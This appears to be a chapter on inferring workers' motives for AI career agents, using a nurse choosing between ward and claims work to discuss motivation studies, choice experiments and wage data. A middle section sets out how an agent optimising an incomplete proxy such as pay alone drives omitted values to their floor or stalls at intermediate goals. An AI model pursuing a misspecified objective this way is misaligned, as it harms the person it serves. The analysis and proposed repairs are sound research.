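More than 100 experiments have tested whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation, and researchers who pooled the results came to opposite conclusions. Cameron and Pierce concluded in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to prevent in practice, while Deci, Koestner and Ryan found in 1999 that it was pervasive. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* compares the two results and proposes an explanation for the difference.

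Even the early experiments that found harm found it only under certain conditions. As Gneezy and Rustichini summarise them, rewards reduced people's interest when the rewards depended on performance, but not when the payment was fixed or when people learned about the reward only after they had finished. Telling people they had done well made them more interested. A salary looks much more like the fixed payment than like Deci's money per puzzle.

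Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa add that this research mostly measured what people did in their free time. In Deci's experiment, the extra effort on the paid day was twice as large as any other effect, but the drop on the third day, after the pay had stopped, became the famous result. People rarely keep doing a job after the pay stops, so for salaried employment the relevant question is how they perform while they are being paid.

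Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled forty years of research on how intrinsic motivation and incentives relate to performance. According to Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa, they found that people with more intrinsic motivation performed better, and that the link was stronger when there were incentives. It was strongest when the incentives were only loosely connected to performance, as a salary is, and weaker when people were paid directly for results. A review by Gerhart and Fang (2015) found that no kind of extrinsic motive was associated with lower intrinsic motivation. Wanting a job for the sake of one's longer-term goals was strongly correlated with intrinsic motivation, at between 0.64 and 0.80. Gerhart and Ledford (2013) had already called the supposed harm from extrinsic rewards "more smoke than fire" in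 the subtitle of *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*.

Those correlations are weak evidence because they compare different people, and someone with a good job is likely to enjoy both the work and the pay. They don't show what would happen if the hospital started paying this nurse by the patient. The findings of Cerasoli and colleagues don't support the weighted sum either. If intrinsic motivation counts for more under a salary than under payment by results, its weight depends on how the job pays. They also measured performance rather than utility, so applying their result to the formula is another assumption.

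Employers often behave as if the two motives were opposites. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa describe a start-up that cancelled a candidate's second interview in 2017 because she had asked about pay and benefits, although a co-founder later apologised and invited her back. In their four studies, hiring managers and business students assumed that candidates who mentioned pay or benefits cared less about the work itself, and marked them down for it. A nurse who asks about the salary first may still care a great deal about her patients, but an agent trained on managers' hiring decisions would probably learn the same prejudice.

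Taken together, the evidence suggests that the weighted sum is a reasonable approximation for comparing two salaried jobs. It is most likely to go wrong when an offer brings money into something the person does for free, or pays for each unit of output, or makes a good deed look like a way of earning. A designer can allow for payment by output with one more term:

*U* = ln *w* + *b* × meaning − *k* × tied × meaning

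Here "tied" is 1 if pay depends directly on output and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the weight that meaning loses when it does. With *k* at zero, this is the weighted sum again, with the status term left out for brevity. Suppose the hospital offers the nurse a bonus that depends on how many patients she sees and is worth about $3,000 a year. Going from $72,000 to $75,000 adds 0.041 to her utility. If the bonus also cuts the weight on meaning from 0.15 to 0.10, she loses 0.05 and is slightly worse off despite the extra money. By the weighted sum alone, she would be better off with the bonus. The experiments don't give a value of *k* for nurses, and it could well be zero.

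### Leaving a motive out

Getting a weight wrong usually costs a person much less than leaving the motive out. Suppose the nurse can now do both kinds of work, and an agent splits her 40-hour week between claims at $50 an hour and the ward at $40. If she spends *h* hours on the ward, her weekly pay is $2,000 − 10*h*. Let her utility be:

*U* = ln(2,000 − 10*h*) + 0.2 ln(1 + *h*)

The second term is the value of ward work to her, with a weight of 0.2 and diminishing returns. One more ward hour costs her $10, which lowers the first term by 10/(2,000 − 10*h*) and raises the second by 0.2/(1 + *h*). Her best split is where these two changes are equal, at 32.5 ward hours and $1,675 a week.

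An agent that maximises pay gives her 40 hours of claims. This raises her pay to $2,000, 19 per cent more than at her best split, so the agent has done well on its only measure. But her utility falls from 8.126 to 7.601. The hospital and the insurer would have to cut her pay at the best split by 41 per cent, from $1,675 to $991, to lower her utility as much.

The table compares this with some other objectives an agent might have, all scored with her true utility function.

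| What the agent maximises | Ward hours | Weekly pay | Loss, as a pay cut at her best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her true utility | 32.5 | $1,675 | none |
| Her utility with the ward weight halved to 0.1 | 17.3 | $1,827 | 3.4% |
| Pay, with at least 20 ward hours | 20 | $1,800 | 2.1% |
| Ward hours only | 40 | $1,600 | 0.5% |
| Pay only | 0 | $2,000 | 41% |

Halving the weight does her little harm because the agent still gives ward hours some value, and the first few matter most. On these numbers, her first ward hour costs $10 and is worth about as much to her as a 15 per cent pay rise. The agent that ignores pay does almost no harm, since the ward pays nearly as well as the claims desk. The invented utility function produces this lopsided result, and a nurse who cared less about the ward would get a different one. If the weight were below 0.005, the pay-only agent would be right, because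 her best split would include no ward hours.

Employers have a version of the same problem. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. At the claims desk, for example, the insurer can count the claims the nurse reviews but can't easily see how carefully she reads them. She has a certain amount of attention to divide between speed and care. How tired she gets depends only on the total, and she would do a fair day's work without any bonus.

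With a flat salary, she has no reason to favour speed over care, so she is willing to divide her attention as the insurer asks. If the insurer adds a small bonus for each claim, every bit of attention she moves from care to speed earns her money without tiring her more, so in the model she moves all of it. If careless reviews are worthless to the insurer, its best contract has no bonus, even if she doesn't mind an unpredictable income. If speed and care aren't perfect substitutes, the best bonus may be small rather than zero, but it is still lower than if speed were her only task.

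*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on the dangers of AI systems with the wrong objectives, connects reward design to this line of economics. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can weaken the bonus because the worker has other motives that guide her work when it shrinks. This remedy doesn't work for an agent that has only its objective. Halving every reward leaves its ranking of plans unchanged, so the pay-only agent would still put the nurse at the claims desk for 40 hours.

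### When an incomplete objective does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a set of theorems about how bad this can get. It describes the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about, such as pay, ward hours and sleep. More of any attribute is better for her, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The agent's proxy objective includes only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the agent keeps improving its score on those.

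Their first theorem applies when the agent's improvements settle into a final state. Every attribute missing from the proxy is then at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Its score would go up, so the state would not be final. In the nurse's week, any plan that includes an hour on the ward leaves $10 unearned, so the agent stops only when ward hours reach zero.

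Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually drive the person's utility below any given level, however low. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A cleverer algorithm or a different choice of attributes doesn't help as long as the proxy still leaves something out.

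Unfortunately for designers, the first condition is easy to meet. For example, it holds when the person's utility is a sum of separate terms with returns that diminish towards nothing, provided that the resource costs also add up and never become negligible. The weighted sum with logarithms is of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four are at 5. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. In their calculations, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, ending below its starting level whichever pair of goals the system optimised.

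The second condition protects the nurse from unlimited harm. Her ward hours can't go below zero, and at zero the term 0.2 ln(1 + *h*) is 0. If the designer had written 0.2 ln *h* instead, the term would fall without limit as her ward hours approached zero, just as the logarithm of pay does. The model would then treat a week without ward work as an infinite loss rather than a serious one, and no salary could make up for it. In practice, the floors depend on what the agent controls. An agent that can only rearrange her rota can do limited damage. One that can also book extra shifts, cancel her holidays and answer the hospital on her behalf can harm her health and her friendships, which can get much worse than a bad rota would make them.

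An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that should only be a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, *M*, but then commits the agent to a long stretch in an ordinary state. If that stretch lasts 100 steps, going for the final goal earns about *M*/100 per step. If the proxy objective gives *M*/20 per step for being at the intermediate goal, the agent earns more by staying there for ever. Designers could easily make this mistake with pay. If the nurse is saving to retrain as a midwife, an agent rewarded each month for her savings may keep finding reasons for her to save a little longer.

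Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to fix an incomplete proxy. The first is to forbid the agent to change anything the proxy leaves out. If the nurse currently spends 20 hours a week on the ward, the agent must keep her hours there at 20 and can raise her pay only in other ways, such as finding an insurer with a better hourly rate. Any rise in pay is then a real gain to her. But this requires a complete list of what she cares about, and a designer who had one could have put everything on it into the proxy. A partial list still helps. In the table, a minimum of 20 ward hours cut the loss from 41 to 2.1 per cent.

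The second repair is to let the person change the proxy as the agent goes along. At each point she should pick the attributes that currently give her the most utility for the resources they use, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*)

The numerator is the extra utility from a little more of attribute *i*, and the denominator is the extra resources it takes. For the nurse, the resource is potential pay, and an hour on the ward uses up $10 of it. When she spends all her time on claims, a dollar given up for ward hours adds 0.02 to her utility, while a dollar of pay adds 0.0005. Her utility is 40 times as sensitive to ward hours, so she tells the agent to increase them. The gap narrows as ward hours rise, and at 32.5 hours the two sensitivities are equal and she tells it to stop. Each increase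 up to that point leaves her better off.

This guarantee also has conditions. The agent must not waste anything, so that whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. Otherwise it might give up much of something she cares about for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. It must also change things slowly enough for her to react. A rota that shifts by an hour a week would give the nurse time to notice that she misses her patients, whereas an agent that resigned her ward post on the first day would not. In theory, combining the two repairs does better still. If at each step the agent trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds the rest fixed, the process ends at the person's best state. But she has to know which attributes are the most and least sensitive, and what she says matters to her at work may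 not match what she would give up pay for.

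## Asking workers to choose between jobs

An agent could ask the nurse how much pay matters to her compared with status or meaning and use her answers as weights, but research on pay suggests that those weights would be wrong. Rynes, Gerhart and Minette (2004), in *The importance of pay in employee motivation*, report that most human resources professionals appear to think employees exaggerate the importance of pay in surveys. The studies they review suggest that employees understate it, because pay matters more in what people do than in what they say. The Citibank representatives who ranked pay seventh for Heath may well have understated its importance too.

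On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes two sets of polls about eight features of a job: money, control, respect, time, health, flow, happiness and meaning. In one set people picked from four options, and in the other they wrote down a weight relative to money. Individuals differed a lot, but the average weights differed only weakly, and the pattern differed between the two sets. Hanson thinks workers are being evasive, because a worker who tells her boss exactly what she values also tells him how much he could demand before she quits. She may not know the answer herself, either. He expects this reluctance to hold back the spread of career agents.

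The polls are weak evidence for the theory, because people with clear but different priorities would also produce similar averages. But the incentive he describes is real. The nurse has good reason to hide her priorities from an agent that a hospital's recruiters pay for, but little reason to do so with one that works only for her.

### From choices to willingness to pay

In a choice experiment, researchers describe two jobs, set the pay and amenities of each at random, and ask which one the person would take. An amenity is any feature of a job other than pay that a worker may value, such as working from home or doing useful work. People don't have to say how much pay or any amenity matters to them.

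The random draw matters because in ordinary wage data high pay tends to come with other desirable job features. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, found that Americans with a formal arrangement to work from home earn about 10 per cent more than otherwise similar workers. This is more likely because workers with scarce skills get both higher pay and home working than because employers have to pay people extra to stay at home. When pay is drawn at random, it has no connection with the rest of the job description, so researchers can separate its effect from the effects of the job's other features.

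Suppose the agent shows the nurse many pairs of jobs, each with one ward job and one claims job at random salaries. It assumes that the utility of a job to her is:

*V* = 5 ln *w* + 0.8125 × ward + *ε*

Here *w* is the salary, "ward" is 1 for the ward job and 0 for the claims job, and *ε* (epsilon) covers anything else that affects her choice at that moment, such as a bad shift the night before. The two weights are invented. Pay needs a weight this time because the weights also determine how often *ε* reverses the ranking.

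The logit model assumes that *ε* is a fresh random draw for each job from one particular distribution, the type I extreme value distribution. Under that assumption, the probability that she picks the ward depends only on *D*, the ward's lead in utility before *ε* comes in:

*P*(ward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*D*))

For her two real offers, the ward's lower salary subtracts 5 × ln(80/72), or 0.527, from *D*, and the work itself adds 0.8125. *D* is therefore about 0.286, and the probability is 0.57. The table keeps the claims job at $80,000 and varies the ward salary.

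| Ward salary | *D* | Probability that she picks the ward |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| $72,000 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| $68,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| $60,000 | −0.63 | 0.35 |

A researcher sees only the choices and has to infer the weights from them. The logarithm of the odds gives *D*. If people like the nurse pick the ward 69.3 per cent of the time at equal pay, the odds are 0.693 to 0.307. Their logarithm, 0.81, is the weight on ward work. When the ward salary falls to $72,000, *D* drops by 0.527. Dividing that by the drop in log pay, 0.105, gives a weight on pay of 5. In practice a computer uses all the pairs at once and searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

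Setting the utilities of the two jobs equal and solving for the cut in salary gives the nurse's willingness to pay for ward work:

willingness to pay = 1 − exp(−0.8125 / 5) = 0.15

The nurse would give up 15 per cent of her pay for ward work, so $68,000 on the ward is as good to her as $80,000 at the claims desk. The percentage depends only on the ratio of the weights, but their size affects how predictable her choices are, so another nurse with the same priorities could be much more or less predictable. If both weights were ten times larger, she would still give up 15 per cent, but she would pick the ward over her actual claims offer with probability 0.95 instead of 0.57.

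Ten or so choices from one person aren't enough to estimate her weights with much precision, so researchers usually pool many people's answers and estimate either the average weights or how the weights vary across the group. An agent could start a new user with the average weights for similar people and adjust them as she answers. It could also choose each question to reveal as much as possible given her earlier answers. Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren (2026) did this in *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff*, showing 20 pairs of hypothetical jobs to each of about 1,000 students at the University of Oslo.

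### Applicants for a call-centre job

The answers in a choice experiment usually have no consequences. Mas and Pallais got closer to a real decision by putting theirs in the application form for a national call centre they staffed in 2016. They advertised in 68 American metropolitan areas without stating the hours or location. Around 7,000 applicants then read two descriptions of the job and chose the one they preferred. In the main comparisons, one was an office job, 40 hours a week from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and the other had a different arrangement, such as the option of working from home. The hourly pay of the two jobs differed by a random amount, from nothing to $5.

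Applicants knew that the jobs described might not be the ones on offer. Mas and Pallais promised not to look at the choices before deciding whom to hire, which should have weakened the motive that Hanson describes. The table gives the average value of each arrangement compared with the standard job, and the same value as a share of the average wage of about $17.

| Arrangement | Value per hour | Share of pay |
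|---|---|---|
| Worker chooses the schedule | $0.48 | 3% |
| Worker chooses the number of hours, up to 40 | −$0.22 | −1% |
| Option of working from home | $1.33 | 8% |
| All three of the above | $1.17 | 7% |
| Employer sets the hours with a week's notice | −$3.41 | −20% |

Individual applicants differed widely from these averages. About 60 per cent put no value on choosing their own schedule, while the quarter who valued it most would give up at least 10 per cent of their pay for it. Almost 40 per cent would have refused the job with employer-set hours even for 25 per cent more money. They mainly disliked working evenings and weekends, and minded the unpredictability much less. An agent that assumed every user valued flexible scheduling at the average of 3 per cent of pay would be wrong about most of them.

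These applicants wanted call-centre work. Three-quarters were women, and 61 per cent were unemployed. Mas and Pallais asked similar questions in a survey of about 1,950 people across the United States, with no job at stake, and got very similar valuations. This suggests that hypothetical choices are a reasonable guide to real ones, at least for arrangements as familiar as these. Researchers have since given AI models the same choices.

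### Applicants who answered at random

Mas and Pallais found in three ways that many applicants weren't reading carefully. Some people saw two identical jobs, one marked as unavailable with a request to choose the other, and 13.0 per cent of them chose the unavailable one. On the page after the choice, 13.3 per cent gave the wrong answer when asked what kind of schedule they had just picked. And 14.5 per cent chose the job without the amenity even when it paid $5 an hour less. Someone who picks at random gets a two-way choice wrong half the time, so the share answering at random must be about twice these figures, or between 26 and 29 per cent.

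If *a* is the share of people who answer at random, half of them land on each job, so:

observed share = (1 − *a*) × true share + *a*/2

The true share is the share among applicants who paid attention. Suppose 29 per cent of applicants paid no attention and chose at random between two jobs, and 80 per cent of all applicants picked a particular job. Then the true share is (0.80 − 0.145) / 0.71, or about 92 per cent. An observed share of 50 per cent stays at 50 per cent, so the correction barely changes the estimate of the typical person's willingness to pay, but it matters at the extremes. Without it, a researcher would conclude that about one applicant in seven would give up nearly 30 per cent of their pay to avoid arrangements such as home working. An agent trained on the uncorrected data would mistake inattention for a strong dislike of such arrangements.

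The correction based on the $5 gap assumes that no attentive worker would choose the job without the amenity on those terms. This may not be quite true, because when Mas and Pallais asked workers on Mechanical Turk to explain their choices, some said they preferred fixed hours because they doubted they could make themselves work otherwise. But the other two tests don't depend on workers' tastes, and they gave nearly the same result.

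This kind of correction works for a group, but it can't identify which applicants answered at random, so an agent with one answer from one nurse can't apply it to her. She would probably answer questions about her own career more carefully than people fill in an application form. The agent could still check how carefully she is answering by including a few pairs in which one job is plainly better, and by repeating a pair later with the order reversed.

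### Other experiments and other ways of asking

Researchers have now run choice experiments on dozens of amenities. *Job Ads as Signals* (Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues, 2026) averages the published estimates and finds that people would give up 12.7 per cent of their pay to work entirely from home, 10.5 per cent for meaningful work, and 22 per cent to avoid shift work. An agent that relied on these averages would send the nurse to the claims desk even at equal pay if the ward put her on shifts. The 15 per cent invented for her covers the whole ward job, including shifts, so her preferences would be far from typical.

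Two of the most influential studies cover different groups. Maestas and colleagues (2023) studied working conditions in the United States, and theirs is the only study in the collection to value being able to sit at work, at 11.2 per cent of pay. They also found that the value of one amenity mostly doesn't depend on the others, which supports using a weighted sum. Wiswall and Zafar asked undergraduates about jobs they might hold in future. They are the only source for the value of having more male colleagues, which is 0.1 per cent of pay. Averaged across their study and one other, people would give up 17.9 per cent of their pay to avoid an extra 10 per cent chance of losing the job.

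Estimates of how much workers value the same amenity can differ widely. For working entirely from home, they range from 2 to 25 per cent of pay, partly because the studies surveyed different people and described the arrangement differently.

An experiment in Egypt isolated the effect of how people are asked. Feld, Nagy and Osman (2019), in *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, surveyed 1,934 people who had gone to a Cairo organisation for help finding work, most of it manual. They randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of question. Some people stated the lowest salary they would accept for a job with given features. Others picked that salary from a printed list. The rest accepted or refused a job at a stated salary, then did so again at a higher or lower one. Everyone also took part in a choice experiment.

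Health insurance for the worker was worth 12.2 per cent of pay by the first method, 4.9 per cent by the list, 7.2 per cent by the accept-or-refuse questions and 2.95 per cent by the choice experiment. All four methods were supposed to measure the same thing, so at least three of the figures must be wrong.

The answers help to show which methods to distrust. When people could name any salary, 98 per cent of their answers were multiples of 100 Egyptian pounds, and a few very high answers distorted the averages. Among those given a printed list, half saw salaries from 1,000 to 2,200 pounds and half saw 1,400 to 2,600. People with the lower list named minimum salaries about 230 pounds lower, which is more than half the 400-pound difference between the lists. The accept-or-refuse questions produced almost the same compensation, 180 to 192 pounds, for journeys of 60, 90 and 120 minutes. In the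 choice experiment, compensation rose with journey time from 94 to 176 to 256 pounds, as one would expect if people dislike travelling.

These checks show that the choice experiment gave consistent answers, but they don't prove that its 2.95 per cent is correct. A later version, *What Do Jobseekers Want?* (Feld and Osman, 2022), adds some outside evidence. It compares the methods with a follow-up survey and earlier research, and concludes that choice experiments perform best. Ordinary ways of asking are therefore risky for designers. "What is the least you would accept?" produced the noisiest answers in Cairo, and a slider from $50,000 to $90,000 works like a printed list. The nurse's answer might be thousands of dollars higher on a slider from $60,000 to $100,000.

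### A transport pass worth twice its price

Most amenities have no price, so a researcher can't check whether an estimate of their value is right. Adrjan and colleagues found one with a price, Germany's Deutschlandticket, which allows unlimited travel on nearly all local and regional public transport. At the time of their survey, anyone could buy it for €63 a month. The supply is unlimited, and a pass from an employer is the same as one bought privately, so nobody should give up more than €63 a month in take-home pay to get one through a job.

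In early 2026 the researchers showed ten pairs of job adverts to each of 6,000 employed Germans. The adverts were for jobs in each person's occupation, at salaries from 20 per cent below to 30 per cent above their current pay. They looked real, with the employer's name blurred. The researchers randomly chose which adverts included a free pass and which included other amenities, such as training or extra holiday.

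The results for the other amenities were close to those of earlier studies. People would give up 12.4 per cent of their pay to work entirely from home, 6.5 per cent for a flexible schedule and 10.1 per cent for five more days of holiday. They would give up 2.9 per cent, or €1,387 a year, for the pass, although it costs €756.

Tax explains part of the gap, because someone who buys the pass needs more than €63 of gross salary to pay for it. Adrjan and colleagues calculated that the pass could be worth at most about €97.50 a month in gross pay, or 2.5 per cent, after settling doubtful points of tax law in favour of a higher limit. The average of 2.9 per cent is slightly above that limit, but it should be well below it, because only about 17 per cent of Germans hold a pass and so most people evidently think it isn't worth €63. People who correctly stated the price at the end of the survey gave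 up the most, more than €200 a month, which is about twice the limit for them.

City dwellers would give up €181 a month for the pass, people in towns €120 and people in the countryside €77, which is the order one would expect. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the inflated amounts. Showing a random half of people the price before they started made little difference. Carelessness wasn't to blame either, since 96.2 per cent passed an attention check. The pass was worth about 3 per cent of pay whether it was the only difference between two adverts or one of several, so people hadn't lost track of complicated comparisons.

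### What people read into an advert

Adrjan and colleagues favour the explanation that people treat an amenity as a clue about the rest of the job. To test this, they showed each person one advert with a random set of amenities and asked how likely the employer was to have various features that the advert didn't mention. When the advert included the pass, people thought it 7 percentage points more likely that staff got discounts, 5 points more likely that the firm cared about sustainability and 3 points more likely that there was a company pension. When it offered home working, people expected the job to be better on all ten features in the survey, including stress and friendliness to families.

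The effect on a choice experiment is easy to write down. The weight that comes out of the logit model is:

*β*\* = *β* + Σ *β<sub>k</sub>* × *γ<sub>k</sub>*

Here *β* is the weight on the amenity itself, *β<sub>k</sub>* is the weight on some unlisted feature *k*, and *γ<sub>k</sub>* is how much the amenity raises the person's estimate that the job has that feature. Suppose good colleagues are worth 1.25 to the nurse, and the word "ward" makes her 25 percentage points more confident of finding them. This adds 1.25 × 0.25, or 0.3125, to the estimated weight on ward work. If ward work itself is worth 0.5 to her, the experiment's estimate is 0.8125.

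The difference would change her decision. With a weight of 0.5, she would give up 9.5 per cent of her pay for ward work alone, so the ward would have to pay about $72,400 to match the claims job, and the hospital is offering $72,000. If her colleagues on this ward would be no better than those at the insurer, the claims job is slightly better for her, and an agent using 0.8125 would wrongly recommend the ward. If the agent later learned that the colleagues were excellent and added points for them on top of 0.8125, it would count part of their value twice.

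Telling people to assume that the jobs are otherwise identical doesn't stop them from inferring other differences. Studies of this kind, including those by Maestas and colleagues and by Wiswall and Zafar, commonly give this instruction. Adrjan and colleagues gave it to a random half of their respondents, and none of the valuations differed detectably between the two halves.

People also infer other things about a job from its pay. Those who saw a higher salary were more likely to expect a pension and team events, but also stress. One person who saw an advert offering €5,000 a month guessed that the employer would demand a lot. Another who saw low pay guessed that the boss was greedy or that it was a high-pressure family business. These guesses are a problem because the value of everything else is measured against pay. If the nurse suspects that the insurer pays $80,000 because the work is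 gruelling, the weight of 5 understates how much she cares about money, and dividing by it overstates how much she values ward work. If she takes high pay as a sign of a good employer, the error goes the other way. Adrjan and colleagues can't say which effect is larger.

The evidence that people draw these inferences is strong, since a random draw determined what each person saw, but the evidence that the inferences account for the whole overvaluation is weaker. People who knew the price overvalued the pass by about €100 a month, or roughly 2.5 per cent of average pay. If each of the ten features were worth 1 per cent of pay, the measured changes in beliefs would add only 0.22 percentage points to the value of the pass. Even if the pension alone were worth 22 per cent, the average in earlier studies, the change would add 0.61 points. The rest could come from inferences that the survey didn't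 cover, or from people liking a job more because it has a perk, without working out what the perk is worth.

Choice experiments still rank groups sensibly, as the city and countryside figures show, and they can predict which job people will pick, since people bring the same inferences to real adverts. Adrjan and colleagues cite several studies, including that of Mas and Pallais, as evidence that stated choices closely match real ones. But a designer has to treat the 15 per cent as the price of whatever the nurse imagines when she reads "ward", not of ward work alone. Adding up such figures is riskier still, because home working, a flexible schedule and extra holiday all make an employer seem friendlier to families, so a sum of the three counts that impression three times.

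### Learning from clicks on job adverts

Many agents will never run a choice experiment, but a recommender on a job site can fit the same logit model to its record of the adverts people opened. Clicks are plentiful and come from people who are actually looking for work. But like the Germans in the survey, these people have incomplete information, and they often have even less of it because many adverts don't state the pay. Adrjan and colleagues report that just under half of adverts in the United States include it, and only 13 per cent in Germany.

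When pay is missing, people guess, and the study by Andresen and colleagues shows that they guess badly. In a later stage of the survey, the Oslo students chose between real Norwegian job adverts and estimated the starting salaries. Compared with administrative records of what recent recruits to those jobs earned, their estimates were on average 18 per cent too low. The students also greatly overestimated the extra pay that comes with better jobs. They thought a permanent job paid about 8.5 per cent more than an otherwise identical temporary one, when the real difference was about 2.2 per cent.

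Wrong beliefs about pay make people's choices a worse guide to what they want. When the adverts stated the pay, the students' choices implied about the same willingness to pay as choices between hypothetical jobs had, including 23.3 per cent for a permanent contract and 15.1 per cent for home working. When the adverts left out the pay, the figures were substantially lower. Andresen and colleagues argue that people who expect the better job to also pay more don't think they are giving anything up, so their choices reveal little about what they would sacrifice. An agent that learned from such clicks could conclude that the nurse cares less about a secure contract than she does.

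Students who had first seen the true salaries for ten pairs of adverts raised their guesses about other jobs by 4 per cent, which closed about a fifth of the gap. They still expected permanent contracts and flexible hours to go with much higher pay. Students in Oslo may be worse at guessing pay than a nurse with ten years' experience, who probably knows what hospitals pay but less about what insurers pay.

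So a recommender's weights may be good for one purpose and bad for another. To predict which adverts the nurse will open, the agent should use weights that include her mistaken beliefs, because they affect what she opens. When it advises her on two offers, she has the salaries and contracts in front of her, so it should use weights that leave out her guesses. A designer who trains one model on clicks and uses it for both tasks will tend to recommend jobs with appealing adverts.

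Adrjan and colleagues suggest that firms may advertise an amenity partly for what it implies about the rest of the job. A free transport pass costs an employer little and makes people think better of its pension and culture. If an agent learns that adverts with the pass get more clicks, it will rank them higher, and firms will have more reason to offer the pass whether or not the rest of the job is as good as people assume.

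A recommender that controls what the user sees can fix some of these problems. It can add an estimated salary to every advert that lacks one. It can also randomly vary which verified facts about a job it shows first, so that it isn't learning only from its own earlier rankings. And it can ask the nurse what she assumes about a job. If she opened the ward advert because she expects friendly colleagues and no night shifts, the agent can check both with the hospital before it treats her click as a sign of how much she values ward work. Records of which jobs people take and leave avoid some of these problems, because a worker who has spent a year on a ward no longer has to guess what it is like.

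## Inferring motives from what workers do

Labour economists were drawing conclusions from such records long before job sites existed. They start from Adam Smith's observation that disagreeable jobs have to pay more. If nurses prefer the ward to the claims desk, they will apply to hospitals until hospitals can fill their posts for less and insurers have to offer more. In Sherwin Rosen's 1986 model, this continues until the last nurse to choose the ward would have been just as happy at the insurer. The remaining pay gap is the market price of ward work, which economists call a compensating differential.

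The price is how much that last nurse values the work. If it is $8,000, everyone else on the ward values the work at $8,000 or more, and some might stay for half their salary. If someone can measure the price, an agent could still use it as a starting point for a nurse it knows nothing about.

### Why pay comparisons mislead

The usual method is to compare many workers' pay and calculate how much it changes with each amenity. Sorkin (2017), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, notes that this has worked in a few stark cases, such as jobs with a risk of death. Economists have mostly concluded that amenities explain little else about pay. Sorkin thinks this conclusion may be mistaken, because the method can fail even when amenities matter a lot.

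Differences between workers can hide how much pay they give up to do a particular kind of work, as probably happens with home working. Suppose any nurse would earn $8,000 less on a hospital ward than reviewing claims for an insurer, and experienced nurses earn $10,000 more than others in either job. If nine in ten ward nurses are experienced but only one in ten claims reviewers is, average pay comes to $81,000 in both jobs. A researcher who can't see experience would wrongly conclude that nurses give up no pay to work on the ward.

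Unrecorded differences between jobs similarly distort estimates of what workers want. If ward jobs tend to come with night shifts, hospitals have to pay extra for the nights, which cancels part of the discount for ward work. A rich hospital may also offer both higher pay and better conditions than its neighbour, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if nurses dislike good conditions.

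Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) deals with the differences between workers by comparing several job offers to the same person. Many postdoctoral biologists receive more than one offer before they accept a job, so the salaries can be split up, in outline, like this:

salary offered = researcher's own level + *β* × science + everything else

"Science" is how much room the job leaves scientists for their own research. The researcher's own level covers whatever makes that person worth more to every employer, and *β* is the change in pay that comes with more science. Stern found that *β* was negative, including among offers from non-university employers. The result depended on including the researcher's own level, as expected if abler scientists get offers with both more pay and more science.

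The nurse's two offer letters are data of the same kind. Both offers went to her, so the $8,000 gap doesn't come from differences between nurses, but it still reflects the shifts, commute and pension as well as the work. It also reflects what the hospital has to pay to fill the post, and she may value the ward at far more or far less than $8,000.

### Ranking employers by where people move

Sorkin looks at which employers workers leave and which they join instead, without listing amenities. Suppose the hospital and the insurer employ equal numbers of nurses and make equal numbers of offers to each other's staff. In one year, 60 nurses move from the insurer to the hospital and 40 move the other way. Under the logit model that researchers use for choice experiments, the hospital's average utility is higher than the insurer's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the insurer pays more, the hospital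 must offer something else that nurses value.

With half a million employers, most pairs exchange few workers or none. Sorkin therefore scores all of them together, by a rule close to the one Google's PageRank algorithm uses to rank web pages. Leaving aside differences in size and recruitment, it is:

score of *j* = Σ<sub>k</sub> (moves from *k* to *j* × score of *k*) ÷ (all moves away from *j*)

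An employer scores well if it hires from employers that score well and few people leave it. Sorkin then corrects for other reasons people move. Large firms lose more workers because they have more, and firms that recruit heavily gain more. A worker who leaves a shrinking firm at the same time as an unusually high share of colleagues was probably laid off.

He applied this to American unemployment insurance records from 27 states. More than a third of direct moves from one employer to another came with a cut in earnings, and about 40 per cent were to a lower-paying firm. These moves didn't lead to higher earnings later, so people probably weren't accepting lower pay as an investment in their careers. By his main estimate, about two-thirds of the variation in pay between firms compensates workers for differences in amenities, although the figure is "over half" in the abstract of the 2018 published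 version. He estimated that education had good amenities and that mining and manufacturing had bad ones.

That is fairly good evidence that people give up pay for something, but weak evidence about what. The records don't include hours, so some people may have taken lower-paid jobs because they were shorter, though hours explained only about 15 per cent of the estimated differences between sectors. Sorkin also had no data on working conditions, and his model leaves out the cost of moving and any systematic differences in what people want. An agent could learn from such a ranking that nurses generally prefer one hospital to another, but not why, or whether a particular nurse would agree. If many nurses stay at a bad hospital because they dread looking for another job, the hospital will rank higher than it should.

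### Working back from behaviour to a reward

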